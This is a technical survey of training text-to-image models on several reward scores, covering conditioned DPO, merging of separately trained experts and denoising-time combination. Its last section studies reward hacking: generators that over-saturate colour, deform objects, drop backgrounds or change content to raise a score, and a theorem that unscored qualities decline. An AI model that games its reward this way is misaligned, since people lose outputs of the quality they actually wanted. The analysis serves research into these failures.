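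FLUX.2-dev's score on Arena's leaderboard rose from 1,133 to 1,202, and Ideogram-4's rose from 1,204 to 1,224. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean that people would prefer the trained model to the original about 60% of the time for FLUX.2-dev and 53% for Ideogram-4. The reward mix may not explain the whole gain, because the final models also average several separately trained adapters. The leaderboard votes come from the same site as the votes used to train the preference scorer, so people with different tastes might see a smaller improvement.

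## Keeping the scores apart: conditioned models, separate experts and merging

A weighted sum fixes the relative importance of each axis before training starts. Developers can postpone that decision by keeping the scores separate, either by giving a single model a separate score for each axis or by training several models, each on one scorer.

### Why one label isn't enough

Training on overall preferences can push a model towards the image that is worse on a particular axis. If someone prefers image B of the melancholy playground to image A because B matches the prompt, ordinary DPO also trains the model towards B's weaker composition and less fitting mood.

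This probably happens often. In Jang and colleagues' data, the LAION aesthetic score had a correlation of only 0.01 with people's choices, so the preferred picture must often have been the less beautiful one. Among pairs where the two disagreed, the share in which the model's implied score favoured the more beautiful picture fell to 35% during ordinary DPO training.

A simple remedy is to train only on pairs in which the same picture wins on every axis. With five axes, this filter discarded 82% of the pairs. Five unrelated axes would all agree on only one pair in 16, and the filter would then discard 94%, so the 82% loss doesn't mean that the axes oppose one another.

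### One model for all axes: MCDPO

Jang and colleagues' method, Multi-reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), replaces the single label with a list of results, γ. Each entry is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a tie. On aesthetics, semantic fit and emotion, image A against image B gives γ = (+1, −1, +1). The model receives this list as an extra input alongside the prompt, and the loss for the pair has two parts:

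loss = −log σ( β·[ log( p(A|c,γ) / q(A|c) ) − log( p(B|c,γ) / q(B|c) ) ] )
− log σ( β·[ log( p(B|c,−γ) / q(B|c) ) − log( p(A|c,−γ) / q(A|c) ) ] ).

The first part trains the model to favour A when the input specifies beauty and mood at the expense of fidelity, and the second trains it to favour B when the input specifies the reverse. Each picture is the correct choice for one of the two inputs, so the model can learn from a conflicting pair without one part undoing the other. After training, the user requests a win on beauty, mood and fidelity together.

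The list in the experiments had five entries: a person's choice and the results from the LAION predictor, CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore. Jang and colleagues divided each scorer's range into 100 bins and counted two pictures in the same bin as a tie. The program writes the list as words, such as "win tie", and passes it through the text encoder to an added module, which also receives the prompt and the unfinished image. Training starts with a short stage that updates only the new parts, because they initially have no effect on the output.

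An easy axis can still keep the model from learning a hard one. If the aesthetic difference alone lets the model rank a pair correctly, the loss is already close to zero, and semantic fit gets almost no training. MCDPO therefore randomly hides 15% of the CLIP results and 20% of those from the other scorers by changing them to ties, but it never hides the person's choice.

The list also allows steering at generation time. At each denoising step the model makes one prediction for a win and one for a loss, and the program exaggerates the difference:

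prediction = loss version + s × (win version − loss version), with s greater than 1.

This is classifier-free guidance, which image generators already use to strengthen the influence of the prompt. The user steers towards one axis by asking for a win on that axis alone.

### Results on equal amounts of data

Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in several ways, each time on 18% of the Pick-a-Pic dataset, or about 180,000 pairs. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original. The average also includes PickScore and HPS v2.

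| Training | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.6% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs only | 84.1% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MCDPO | 91.8% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 57.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 83.2% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 77.0% |

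(MCDPO's six figures actually average 81.4%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

The filter alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO. Filtered DPO leads MCDPO by five points on CLIP. None of these models used MPS or ImageReward in training. The two methods are level on MPS, and MCDPO leads by almost four points on ImageReward.

Some of MCDPO's lead may also come from steering rather than training. In a separate test with adjustable steering, its average win rate was 74.5% at the lowest strength and 79.8% at the highest. A developer who can easily generate and score pairs might reasonably choose the filter, which doesn't require changing the model.

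MCDPO's clearest advantage is on conflicting pairs. It reached 77.0% when trained only on these pairs, even though none of them showed a picture winning on every axis. To respond to a request for such a picture, the model had to combine what it learned from different pairs, so it must have separated the axes to some extent.

Human evaluators also gave MCDPO the best average rank of five models over 100 prompts, at 2.14, followed by DSPO at 2.90. On the larger generator SDXL, MCDPO used only 3% of the data and averaged win rates of 69% to 73% on three sets of prompts, compared with 63% to 64% for a DPO model trained on all of it.

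### How separate the axes really are

Jang and colleagues say that MCDPO learns a disentangled representation, in which each axis can change without the others changing. Steering towards one axis at a time tests this claim.

| Steered towards | Aesthetic | CLIP | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 91.8% | 57.6% | 93.4% | 86.2% |
| Aesthetic | 95.8% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| CLIP | 76.5% | 59.0% | 85.1% | 76.4% |
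| HPS v2 | 79.5% | 59.0% | 85.6% | 77.0% |
| PickScore | 79.0% | 57.6% | 85.1% | 78.1% |

Steering towards aesthetics alone reduces the CLIP win rate from 57.6% to 49.3%. This drop is ambiguous by itself, because a win rate of 50% means no change from the original model, as one would expect without steering towards better semantic fit.

Another test removes the ambiguity because it only adds requests. When the model was asked to win on the person's choice and PickScore, its CLIP win rate was 57.2%. Adding a request for aesthetics raised the aesthetic win rate from 81.5% to 94.8% but lowered the CLIP win rate to 49.1%. Adding requests for HPS v2 and then CLIP brought the CLIP win rate back up to 57.6%.

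The last three rows of the table are nearly the same. Steering towards HPS v2 raises the CLIP score exactly as much as steering towards CLIP does. The model seems to have learned one direction for aesthetics and another for general quality and fit, rather than a separate direction for each scorer. This is consistent with the training data, in which CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.47 and hardly at all with the aesthetic score.

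Hiding results reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. When Jang and colleagues trained a model without hiding any results, it had an aesthetic win rate of 96.0% and a CLIP win rate of 49.2%, much like the full model steered towards aesthetics alone. Hiding 10% of results raised the CLIP win rate to 55.6%. Changing only how often CLIP results were hidden, from 0% to 20%, made almost no difference, so the benefit must come mainly from hiding the other results.

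The method also depends on the model receiving the prompt together with the list. Without the module that combines them, the win rate fell to 45.7% on CLIP and 54.4% on MPS, but stayed at 90.0% on aesthetics. Skipping the first training stage also did serious damage. Flipping 20% of the results at random, or using 10 bins instead of 100, changed the average by only about a point.

The mathematical case for separation rests on a strong assumption. The derivation starts from an overall preference that is a weighted sum of the axes, and concludes that the fully trained model's implied score is

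w₁γ₁r₁ + w₂γ₂r₂ + … + a term that doesn't depend on the picture.

A sum of this kind can't describe what people want if a vivid palette improves a joyful scene but spoils a mournful one. The training labels also don't justify so strong a conclusion. In ordinary DPO, the share of people who prefer each picture indicates how far apart the two scores are. In MCDPO, γ already determines which picture the loss favours, so the labels give only the order of the scores, and many other scores would fit them equally well.

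### Separate experts and rewarded soups

Developers can also train one expert per axis, meaning a copy of the generator, or a small adapter for it, that learns from a single scorer. The question is then how to combine the experts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found that simply averaging their weights often works:

combined weights = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … , where the λs add up to 1.

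With two scorers, this takes two training runs, and the user can choose the λs afterwards. Training on a weighted sum takes a new run for each set of weights.

The method relies on two hypotheses. The first is that every score of the combined model is at least as high as the same weighted average of the experts' scores. This holds if the score is concave between the experts. For example, if a model with a single weight θ scores −(θ − 1)², experts at θ = 1 and θ = −1 score 0 and −4. Their average is −2, while the model halfway between them scores −1. The second is that varying the λs traces out the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues proved approximate versions of both for a simplified case that is plausible only while the experts stay close to a shared pre-trained starting point.

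Their image experiment used two aesthetic scorers, the first trained on AVA photographs and the second on a mix of real-life and manga images. Training on the AVA scorer also raised the second score, but the expert trained on the second scorer did poorly on AVA. A mixture with 10% or 20% of the second expert beat the AVA expert on both scores. This is encouraging, but both scorers measure aesthetics, which makes them easy to improve together.

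Averaging failed in one of the MCDPO experiments. Jang and colleagues trained five separate experts with the same conditional design, one for each entry in the list, and merged them. The merged model kept an aesthetic win rate of 84.8%, but its CLIP win rate was 32.3%, far below the original model and below the individual experts, which mostly scored close to 50%. Merging five ordinary DPO experts gave a more normal CLIP win rate of 56.1%. One possible reason is that each conditional expert learned to interpret the win and loss inputs differently, so the averaged model doesn't interpret them well.

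### Repeated merging: MapReduce LoRA

Averaging three experts also shrinks the weight changes each one learned to a third of their size. Chen and colleagues address this in MapReduce LoRA by merging repeatedly. A LoRA is an adapter that leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 32 has 64,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

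In each round, the program trains one adapter per scorer with GRPO, in parallel and from the same model. It then averages the adapters, adds the result permanently to the model and starts the next round with empty adapters. It also resets the reference model for the KL penalty, so in later rounds the penalty no longer measures drift from the original generator.

Chen and colleagues give a proof that the rounds approach the best model for the average of all the scores. They treat each expert as the solution to

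maximise fᵢ(θ) − ‖θ − θₖ‖² / (2η),

where θₖ is the model at the start of round k, and a larger η lets the expert move further. If the scores change smoothly and the average score has no misleading flat spots nearby, every round multiplies the remaining gap by a constant below 1. With a constant of 0.7, four rounds would leave 24% of it.

The proof also includes the claim that the process stops exactly where the average score is highest, which isn't true in general. For example, with one weight θ and the scores f₁ = −3(θ − 1)² and f₂ = −(θ + 1)², the average is highest at θ = 0.5. With η = 1/6, the largest value the proof allows here, the process stops at θ = 1/3. From there the first expert moves to 2/3 and the second to 0, and their average is 1/3 again. Longer training of each expert would bring the stopping point closer to 0, halfway between the two experts' own optima. This shift toward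 the midpoint may be an advantage in practice, because it gives a score with weak gradients more influence than a plain sum would.

The table shows results after four merges on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. "Text" is the accuracy of written words in the image. In the joint training run, one model learned from all three sets of prompts, each with its own scorer.

| Model | SD 3.5 GenEval | SD 3.5 PickScore | SD 3.5 Text | FLUX GenEval | FLUX PickScore | FLUX Text |
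|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 22.01 | 0.57 |
| GenEval expert | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 22.06 | 0.69 |
| PickScore expert | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 23.57 | 0.72 |
| Text expert | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 22.00 | 0.97 |
| One merge (rewarded soup) | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.87 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 22.03 | 0.93 |
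| Four merges | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 22.95 | 0.96 |

Four merges beat one on every measure in the table, but they also took about twice as many training steps on SD 3.5 and more than three times as many on FLUX. With equal total training, ten merges beat one by 12% on GenEval, 11% on text and 1.6% on PickScore. Ten merges were barely better than four. Joint training came closer to matching repeated merging than the rewarded soup did. On SD 3.5, joint training scored slightly higher than repeated merging on GenEval and text but much lower on PickScore. On FLUX, repeated merging scored higher on all three.

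The experts also changed scores they were not trained on. The GenEval expert raised PickScore and text accuracy on both generators, and the PickScore expert raised GenEval and text accuracy. Of the twelve such side effects in the table, only one was negative, a drop of 0.01 in PickScore. The axes therefore need not conflict, at least while the model still makes mistakes that lower every score.

In one exception outside the table, the PickScore expert for FLUX lowered the VILA aesthetic score from 6.63 to 5.51. On SD 3.5, the same kind of expert raised it from 6.03 to 6.76. Chen and colleagues trained the FLUX expert without a KL penalty and the SD 3.5 expert with a small one, which may explain the difference.

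Scores can also stop improving together as more rewards are added. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training SD 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone raised that score to 0.94 and improved text accuracy. As they added rewards for text, PickScore and image quality to the same run, GenEval fell to 0.89, 0.82 and then 0.73.

Users can choose how to weight the experts at the last merge. On SD 3.5 after three merges, giving the GenEval expert 60% of the weight produced a GenEval score of 0.91 and a PickScore of 22.41. Giving the PickScore expert 60% instead produced 0.85 and 22.87. Text accuracy was about 0.9 in both cases. After a single merge, the same two mixtures had text accuracies of only 0.74 and 0.78, so repeated merging lets users favour one score with less loss of text accuracy.

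The approach also worked with five scorers, though it needed 1.66 times as many steps to reach similar levels. For the video generator HunyuanVideo, the merged model beat the visual-quality expert on visual quality (4.81 against 4.37) and the motion expert on motion (1.81 against 1.66), but it had trained for three rounds and those experts for one.

### Control through extra tokens

Chen and colleagues also compress each expert into an extra word for the prompt. They generate images with the expert, then train only the new word's embedding until the unchanged original model produces similar images when given that word. Adding the word to a prompt then nudges the image towards the quality that expert was trained to improve.

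The effect is modest. On SD 3.5, the GenEval word raised the GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.76, about a third of the expert's gain. The PickScore word achieved 17% of its expert's gain, and the text word achieved 7%. When a prompt contains all three, the first has the most influence. Using the words with the merged model raised GenEval by another 0.02 and PickScore by another 0.23. The words were unstable on FLUX, which processes text and image together, so changing a word disturbs both throughout the network.

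### Teaching one model from several experts

Fang and colleagues use merging only as one possible starting point, then train a single student model with the experts as teachers. As the student generates an image, the relevant expert predicts at each denoising step how the image should change next. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's prediction and the expert's. The student therefore gets feedback at every step, whereas GRPO gives it one score for the whole image. The student reached 0.92 on GenEval and 0.94 on text accuracy, close to what the separate experts achieve.

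Later work supports the approach with some reservations. In *FlowMap-OPD* (2026), the combined students still did worse than each expert on its own task, while training on all the rewards jointly lowered SD 3.5's GenEval score below the original model's. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) taught a model that needs only four denoising steps the skills of four experts. That model beat a student taught by the original model on all six measures, but the single-expert students still did better on several of their own criteria.

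These systems choose one teacher for each prompt. That suits separate tasks such as counting objects and writing words. But aesthetics, semantic fit and emotion apply to every picture, so choosing a single teacher for the playground prompt would ignore two of the three axes. Fang and colleagues partly address this by adding a teacher that guides image quality on all prompts.

### Combining experts during denoising

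A developer can also leave the experts' weights alone and combine their predictions while the image forms. The idea follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which each expert's distribution is q·exp(rᵢ/β), up to a constant. If two weights add up to 1, then

p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ ∝ q · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β ),

which is the ideal model for the weighted sum of the two scores.

This is exact for finished images, but a diffusion model works in steps. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the same product at every step. Each expert predicts a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the combination is again normal:

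1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂², μ = σ² · ( w₁μ₁/σ₁² + w₂μ₂/σ₂² ).

If two equally weighted experts have means of 0 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.5, respectively, their combined mean is 0.67, because the expert with the smaller variance has twice the influence.

An earlier method, DeRaDiff, used this procedure as an approximation. Zhang, Wang and Zou prove that it is exact for a modified objective, which scores each step by how the original model would probably finish the picture. Their experiments don't use that objective, because they trained the experts with DPOK, an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

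They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one expert for ImageReward and one for VILA. The table gives both scores, with VILA rescaled to a similar range.

| Weight on ImageReward | Combined during denoising | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.52 | 0.24 and 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 and 0.26 | 0.38 and 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 and 0.02 | 0.65 and −0.12 |

Combining predictions was at least as good on every measure, but it took 10.1 seconds per image instead of 5.1 because both experts must run at every step. The evidence is narrow, since the test used only 25 prompts about coloured objects, such as a purple dog. The variances also differed because the researchers set different noise levels for the two experts. If variance grows with the square of that setting, a nominal weight of 0.5 on ImageReward was really about 0.61.

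### Different axes at different steps

Coarse structure forms early and fine detail late, so a developer could ask for semantic fit first and beauty afterwards. Jang and colleagues tried this with MCDPO, setting aesthetics to a tie for the first 25 of 50 steps and to a win for the rest. Compared with asking for a win on every score throughout, this raised the CLIP win rate from 57.6% to 59.6% and lowered the aesthetic win rate from 91.8% to 90.6%. The average over all six scores did not change.

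Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, train on a single preference score but vary the reward across denoising steps. They reward early steps for moving away from the initial noise, middle steps for the preference score and some variety, and late steps for staying close to the original model's picture. At similar aesthetic scores of about 6, their model raised PickScore from the original model's 21.29 to 21.56, while DDPO, which gives every step the same final reward, lowered it to 20.99.

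In a separate test with PickScore as the target, adding the late stage raised the CLIP score from 0.241 to 0.244. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the training uses a CLIP-type similarity score to detect the stages and reward exploration. *Timing Matters Twice* (2026) applies a related idea to learning from experts, including one for aesthetics, by choosing the steps at which to consult them.

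None of these experiments includes an emotion score. Introducing one late in generation might limit emotion–semantic drift, since the objects in the picture would already be in place. This would probably work better for moods that depend on light and colour than for moods that depend on what the picture shows.

### Which approach suits which need

If the balance between axes will never change, a single joint run is the simplest choice. When several scores apply to the same picture, that run should normalise each axis separately, as GDPO does. Joint training did about as well as repeated merging on SD 3.5, and it produces one model that needs no extra computation per image. Repeated merging makes more sense when one score keeps falling behind in the joint run, as PickScore did.

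When users choose the score weights, MCDPO needs only one model and can change the balance with each request, but adjusting its aesthetic control also changes semantic fit. Averaging experts allows finer mixtures at normal speed, but each mixture is a separate set of model parameters. Combining predictions suits a service where every request has its own score weights and users will accept slower generation.

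Separate experts are the best choice if the developer expects to add axes later. An emotion expert could join existing aesthetic and semantic ones after a single new training run, provided it starts from the same model, whereas MCDPO would need retraining with a longer list. However, the developer has to keep every expert, which *MARBLE* (2026) gives as a reason to train one model on all the rewards. If a new expert has a different architecture, its weights can't be averaged with the others', but *Poly-OPD* (2026) describes a way to train one student model from experts with different architectures and let the user select a mode at generation time.

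## How a model raises one score at the expense of the others

A quality can decline during training even when every scorer works perfectly, if no score covers it and it competes with the rewarded qualities for a limited resource. It can also decline because a scorer mistakenly gives high scores to pictures that people would call worse. Most published cases involve both causes.

### Why unscored qualities decline

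*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a mathematical model in which a person cares about several qualities and a machine adjusts them to maximise an objective that includes only some. Raising any quality uses up a limited resource that they all share.

In an invented example, an image model divides 100 units of a resource among four qualities: beauty, fit to the prompt, mood and correct anatomy. Each quality is worth the square root of the units it gets, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. Scorers measure the first three qualities but not anatomy.

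| Stage of training | Units for each scored quality | Units for anatomy | Scored value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 52 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 31 | 7 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| End | 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The scored value rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the three scores sees steady progress. The total across all four qualities rises only until the split is even, then falls to 17.3, below where it started. Taking the last unit from anatomy lowers its value by a full point and adds only 0.09 to the other three qualities combined.

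Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers or the training method. They assume that the true value and the objective both rise continuously with every quality they include, that the objective omits at least one quality, and that raising any quality brings the machine closer to its resource limit. Under these assumptions, if training maximizes the objective and settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. Otherwise, training could lower an omitted quality slightly and use the freed resource to increase a scored one, raising the objective further.

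A quality at its minimum need not be a disaster. In the example, anatomy can't be worth less than zero, so the total ends only 2.7 points below its best. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the true value falls below any level one cares to name:

- At least one omitted quality must be able to become bad enough.
- Pushing the qualities far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact.

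Diminishing returns are enough to meet the compactness condition under three assumptions. The first is that total value and total resource use are both sums over the qualities. The second is that, as a quality rises, the value it adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero. The third is that raising a quality by one more unit always uses at least some fixed, positive amount of resources.

Anatomy plausibly meets the first condition, since a face with three eyes can ruin even a well-lit picture. The theorem doesn't require total value to be a sum, which is a more doubtful assumption because the worth of one quality can depend on another. It does assume that training optimises the reward fully, which early stopping or a strong KL penalty can prevent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective.

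A model that leaves much of the resource unused can at first improve on every quality. Suppose the generator starts with 10 units on each quality and 60 unused, for a total value of 12.6. Putting all the units into the other qualities and none into anatomy would still raise the total to 17.3. This may be why the separate experts in *MapReduce LoRA* rarely lowered one another's scores. The resource is hard to identify in an image generator. It could be space in the picture, the capacity of the network, or probability, because a model that makes one kind of picture more often must make other kinds less often.

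### One generator trained on four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a range of scores while they trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that generates a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. They trained both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions on four different rewards: HPS, the general preference scorer; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things the prompt names; a language model fine-tuned to judge whether picture and prompt match; and a combination of HPS and the detector.

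| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, LAION aesthetic | Detector, prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colour |
| Object detector | Detector | HPS, LAION aesthetic, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| Prompt match | Prompt match | HPS, LAION aesthetic, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| HPS and detector | Both, moderately | No clear fall | Colour still over-saturated |

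The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues show the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores collapsed soon afterwards. No run consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward, three scores that were not used in training. All four runs produced deformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Strong colour, another visible sign, probably appears because people who compare two pictures at a glance often prefer the more colourful one, and a model can strengthen colour in every picture without learning anything about the prompt. Bare scenes probably appear because a detector finds an object more easily when nothing hides or resembles it.

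Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the trained models on WISE, a set of prompts that require background knowledge. "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rated consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, and every reward raised all three ratings for the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model started with much higher ratings and did not always improve.

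| Janus-Pro 7B | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt match | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Training on HPS greatly improved aesthetics but reduced realism and consistency, as expected. Training on prompt match produced no trade-off in GPT-4o's ratings, although the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell during training. Either GPT-4o's ratings failed to reflect a real decline in appearance, or those three scores exaggerated it. The difference between the two model sizes is consistent with the resource model, in which a weak generator has more room than a strong one to improve on every score.

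### Why a second score helped only partly

On WISE, the combined reward gave the larger model its best consistency and aesthetics, so adding the detector helped, but deformed objects still appeared and the colours stayed unnatural. A test of the scorers by Hong and colleagues explains much of this. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt, with one picture visibly deformed and the other without deformities, and checked which picture each scorer rated higher.

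| Scorer | Preferred the sound picture | Tie | Preferred the deformed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did no better than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs, so in most cases HPS alone would have determined which picture got the higher combined reward. This is also consistent with the colours, which continued to follow HPS, much as an easy axis can crowd out a harder one in MCDPO. In terms of the resource model, the second score added another measured quality but left correct structure almost unmeasured.

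The LAION predictor scored the deformed picture higher in 58% of the pairs, more than chance would explain. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the intact picture 0.227 and the deformed one 0.290. The prompt-match score was also higher for the deformed picture, at 1.0 against 0.60, and the detector gave both 0.9. Hong and colleagues chose the pairs to expose this weakness, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary pictures, but they show that a scorer can fail to penalise obvious faults. The paper adds a separate scorer for such faults, ArtifactReward.

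### Missing backgrounds

A model can also exploit an exact test, because the test checks only what its rules cover. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone. The model drew the requested objects correctly but often simplified the scene or left out the background. GenEval has no rule about backgrounds, so leaving one out does not lower the score and probably makes the objects easier to detect.

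Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. In a joint run with CLIP, HPS and GenEval, the model reached 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.976 when it trained on GenEval alone. With ordinary GRPO, the score fell much further, from 0.962 to 0.771. Slower learning may explain part of these drops, since every run had 300 iterations and the joint runs divided their prompts among three tasks.

Liang and colleagues report that the extra reward delays the shortcuts and makes them milder, but that the shortcuts can still dominate if training goes on long enough. In their runs, the KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but pictures from runs with and without it had similar faults at the same reward. This conflicts with the GenEval experiment in *Flow-GRPO*, where a well-chosen penalty preserved most of the image quality. The evidence that a penalty can help is stronger, because *Flow-GRPO* gives measured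 scores at matched accuracy, whereas Liang and colleagues compare how the pictures look. How much the penalty helps may depend on its size and on the reward.

### Loss of variety

Variety is a property of a set of pictures, so a scorer that rates one picture at a time can't measure it. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured it for FLUX.1-dev before and after training with Flow-GRPO and two faster variants, MixGRPO and TreeGRPO. They generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged the cosine distance between the pictures' embeddings from DINOv2, an image network that none of the rewards used. A higher average means more variety.

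| Reward | Original | Flow-GRPO | MixGRPO | TreeGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.211 | 0.201 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| Text accuracy | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| PickScore | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.183 | 0.176 |

All nine trained models lost variety, even though every run included a KL penalty. The loss was 2–5% with Flow-GRPO but 13–18% with the faster variants, so it depends heavily on the training method. A second measure, based on distances between compressed versions of the pictures, shows the same pattern. The change in this measure matters more than whether it is negative. Li and colleagues treat a negative value as evidence of collapse, but the original FLUX already has one.

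One explanation for the loss of variety is the goal of maximising reward itself. Suppose a generator shows a melancholy playground from ground level nine times for every view from above, and the overhead views score 0.1 lower on average. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.03, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies that ratio by 28, to about 250 ground-level views for every overhead one. The overhead views almost vanish, even though a user might see no difference in quality between the two. GRPO makes this worse because it gives no extra credit to good pictures of a rare kind.

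TMPO replaces the usual advantage with

Aᵢ = log(target share of picture i) − log(current share of picture i),

where both shares are within the group and the target share grows exponentially with the score. A picture that is rarer than its score justifies therefore gets a positive advantage. After training on GenEval, the model reached an accuracy of 0.949, slightly above Flow-GRPO's 0.943, and its variety rose to 0.247, well above the original model's. The formula can't restore a kind of picture that the model has stopped making altogether, because such a picture never appears in a group.

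### Emotion–semantic drift

*Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a target emotion can change what a picture depicts. Its examples come from EmotiCrafter, an earlier system that feeds target values for valence and arousal, each from −3 to 3, into the generator along with the prompt. When the prompt described a boy reading a comic book under a tree, EmotiCrafter replaced the comic with a smartphone at a valence of 0 and an arousal of 3, and made a cat the main subject when both values were 3.

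A model can raise its emotion score by changing what a picture shows, because mood depends partly on content. For example, a model trained to make a meadow exciting can turn it into a festival. An emotion scorer that never sees the prompt cannot penalize the mismatch.

Dang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using groups of 24 pictures. A predictor with fixed weights estimates each picture's valence and arousal, and the reward is the negative straight-line distance from this estimate to the target, as in the playground example.

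To limit the drift, they add a neutral reference image. The model makes this second picture from the same prompt and the same starting noise, but with both emotion values set to zero. The training loss then includes

0.5 × ‖f(emotional picture) − f(neutral picture)‖²,

where f is CLIP's image encoder. The gradient passes only through the emotional picture, so this term pulls it towards the neutral one and not the reverse. Comparing CLIP features instead of pixels leaves more room for changes in light and colour.

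This resembles a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. If training holds every unscored quality constant, and the objective values the scored ones correctly, any gain in the objective is a real gain. The neutral picture stands in for everything the emotion score leaves out, but imperfectly, because it comes from the model in training and can drift too. The penalty also applies to changes a viewer might welcome, such as an empty chair at a sad birthday party.

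In one example, the prompt was "A tranquil lake surrounded by golden autumn trees, misty morning, no people", with valence and arousal both set to 3. The model added a person and a boat without the neutral reference, but left the lake empty with it. A tranquil scene can hardly convey maximum arousal, so any model would have had to compromise on either the prompt or the requested emotion.

The table shows results for 3,300 combinations of prompt and target emotion. Lower errors are better, as are higher scores on CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality.

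| Model | Valence error | Arousal error | CLIPScore | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiCrafter | 1.510 | 1.828 | 27.74 | 0.917 |
| SD 3.5, emotion inputs but no reward training | 1.609 | 1.846 | 26.82 | 0.895 |
| SD 3.5, emotion reward only | 1.097 | 1.375 | 28.65 | 0.816 |
| SD 3.5, emotion reward and neutral reference | 1.132 | 1.492 | 30.18 | 0.861 |

The neutral reference raised CLIPScore by 1.53 points and made both emotion errors slightly worse, as one would expect if some of the emotional accuracy had come from changing the content. But the emotion reward alone also raised CLIPScore, compared with the same generator before reward training. Much of the drift in content therefore seems to come from how the system feeds in the emotion values rather than from the reward. However, Dang and colleagues' training curves show CLIPScore falling mildly as the emotion reward rises, so the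 reward may still add some drift.

Training with the neutral reference but no emotion reward gave errors of 1.174 for valence and 1.652 for arousal. Most of the improvement in valence therefore doesn't require the emotion reward, and it is hard to explain why. The reward makes a clearer difference to arousal.

The errors are also large for a scale from −3 to 3. If the five target values on each axis are evenly spaced, a model whose pictures always scored as neutral would have an average error of 1.8. EmotiCrafter's arousal error is at least that large, and the best-balanced model improves on it by only 17%.

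The combined system's CLIP-IQA score is 6% below EmotiCrafter's. EmotiCrafter uses a different generator, SDXL, which accounts for some of the gap. About 0.022 of the 0.056 gap existed before reward training. The emotion reward alone lowered quality much further, and the neutral reference recovered a little over half of that drop.

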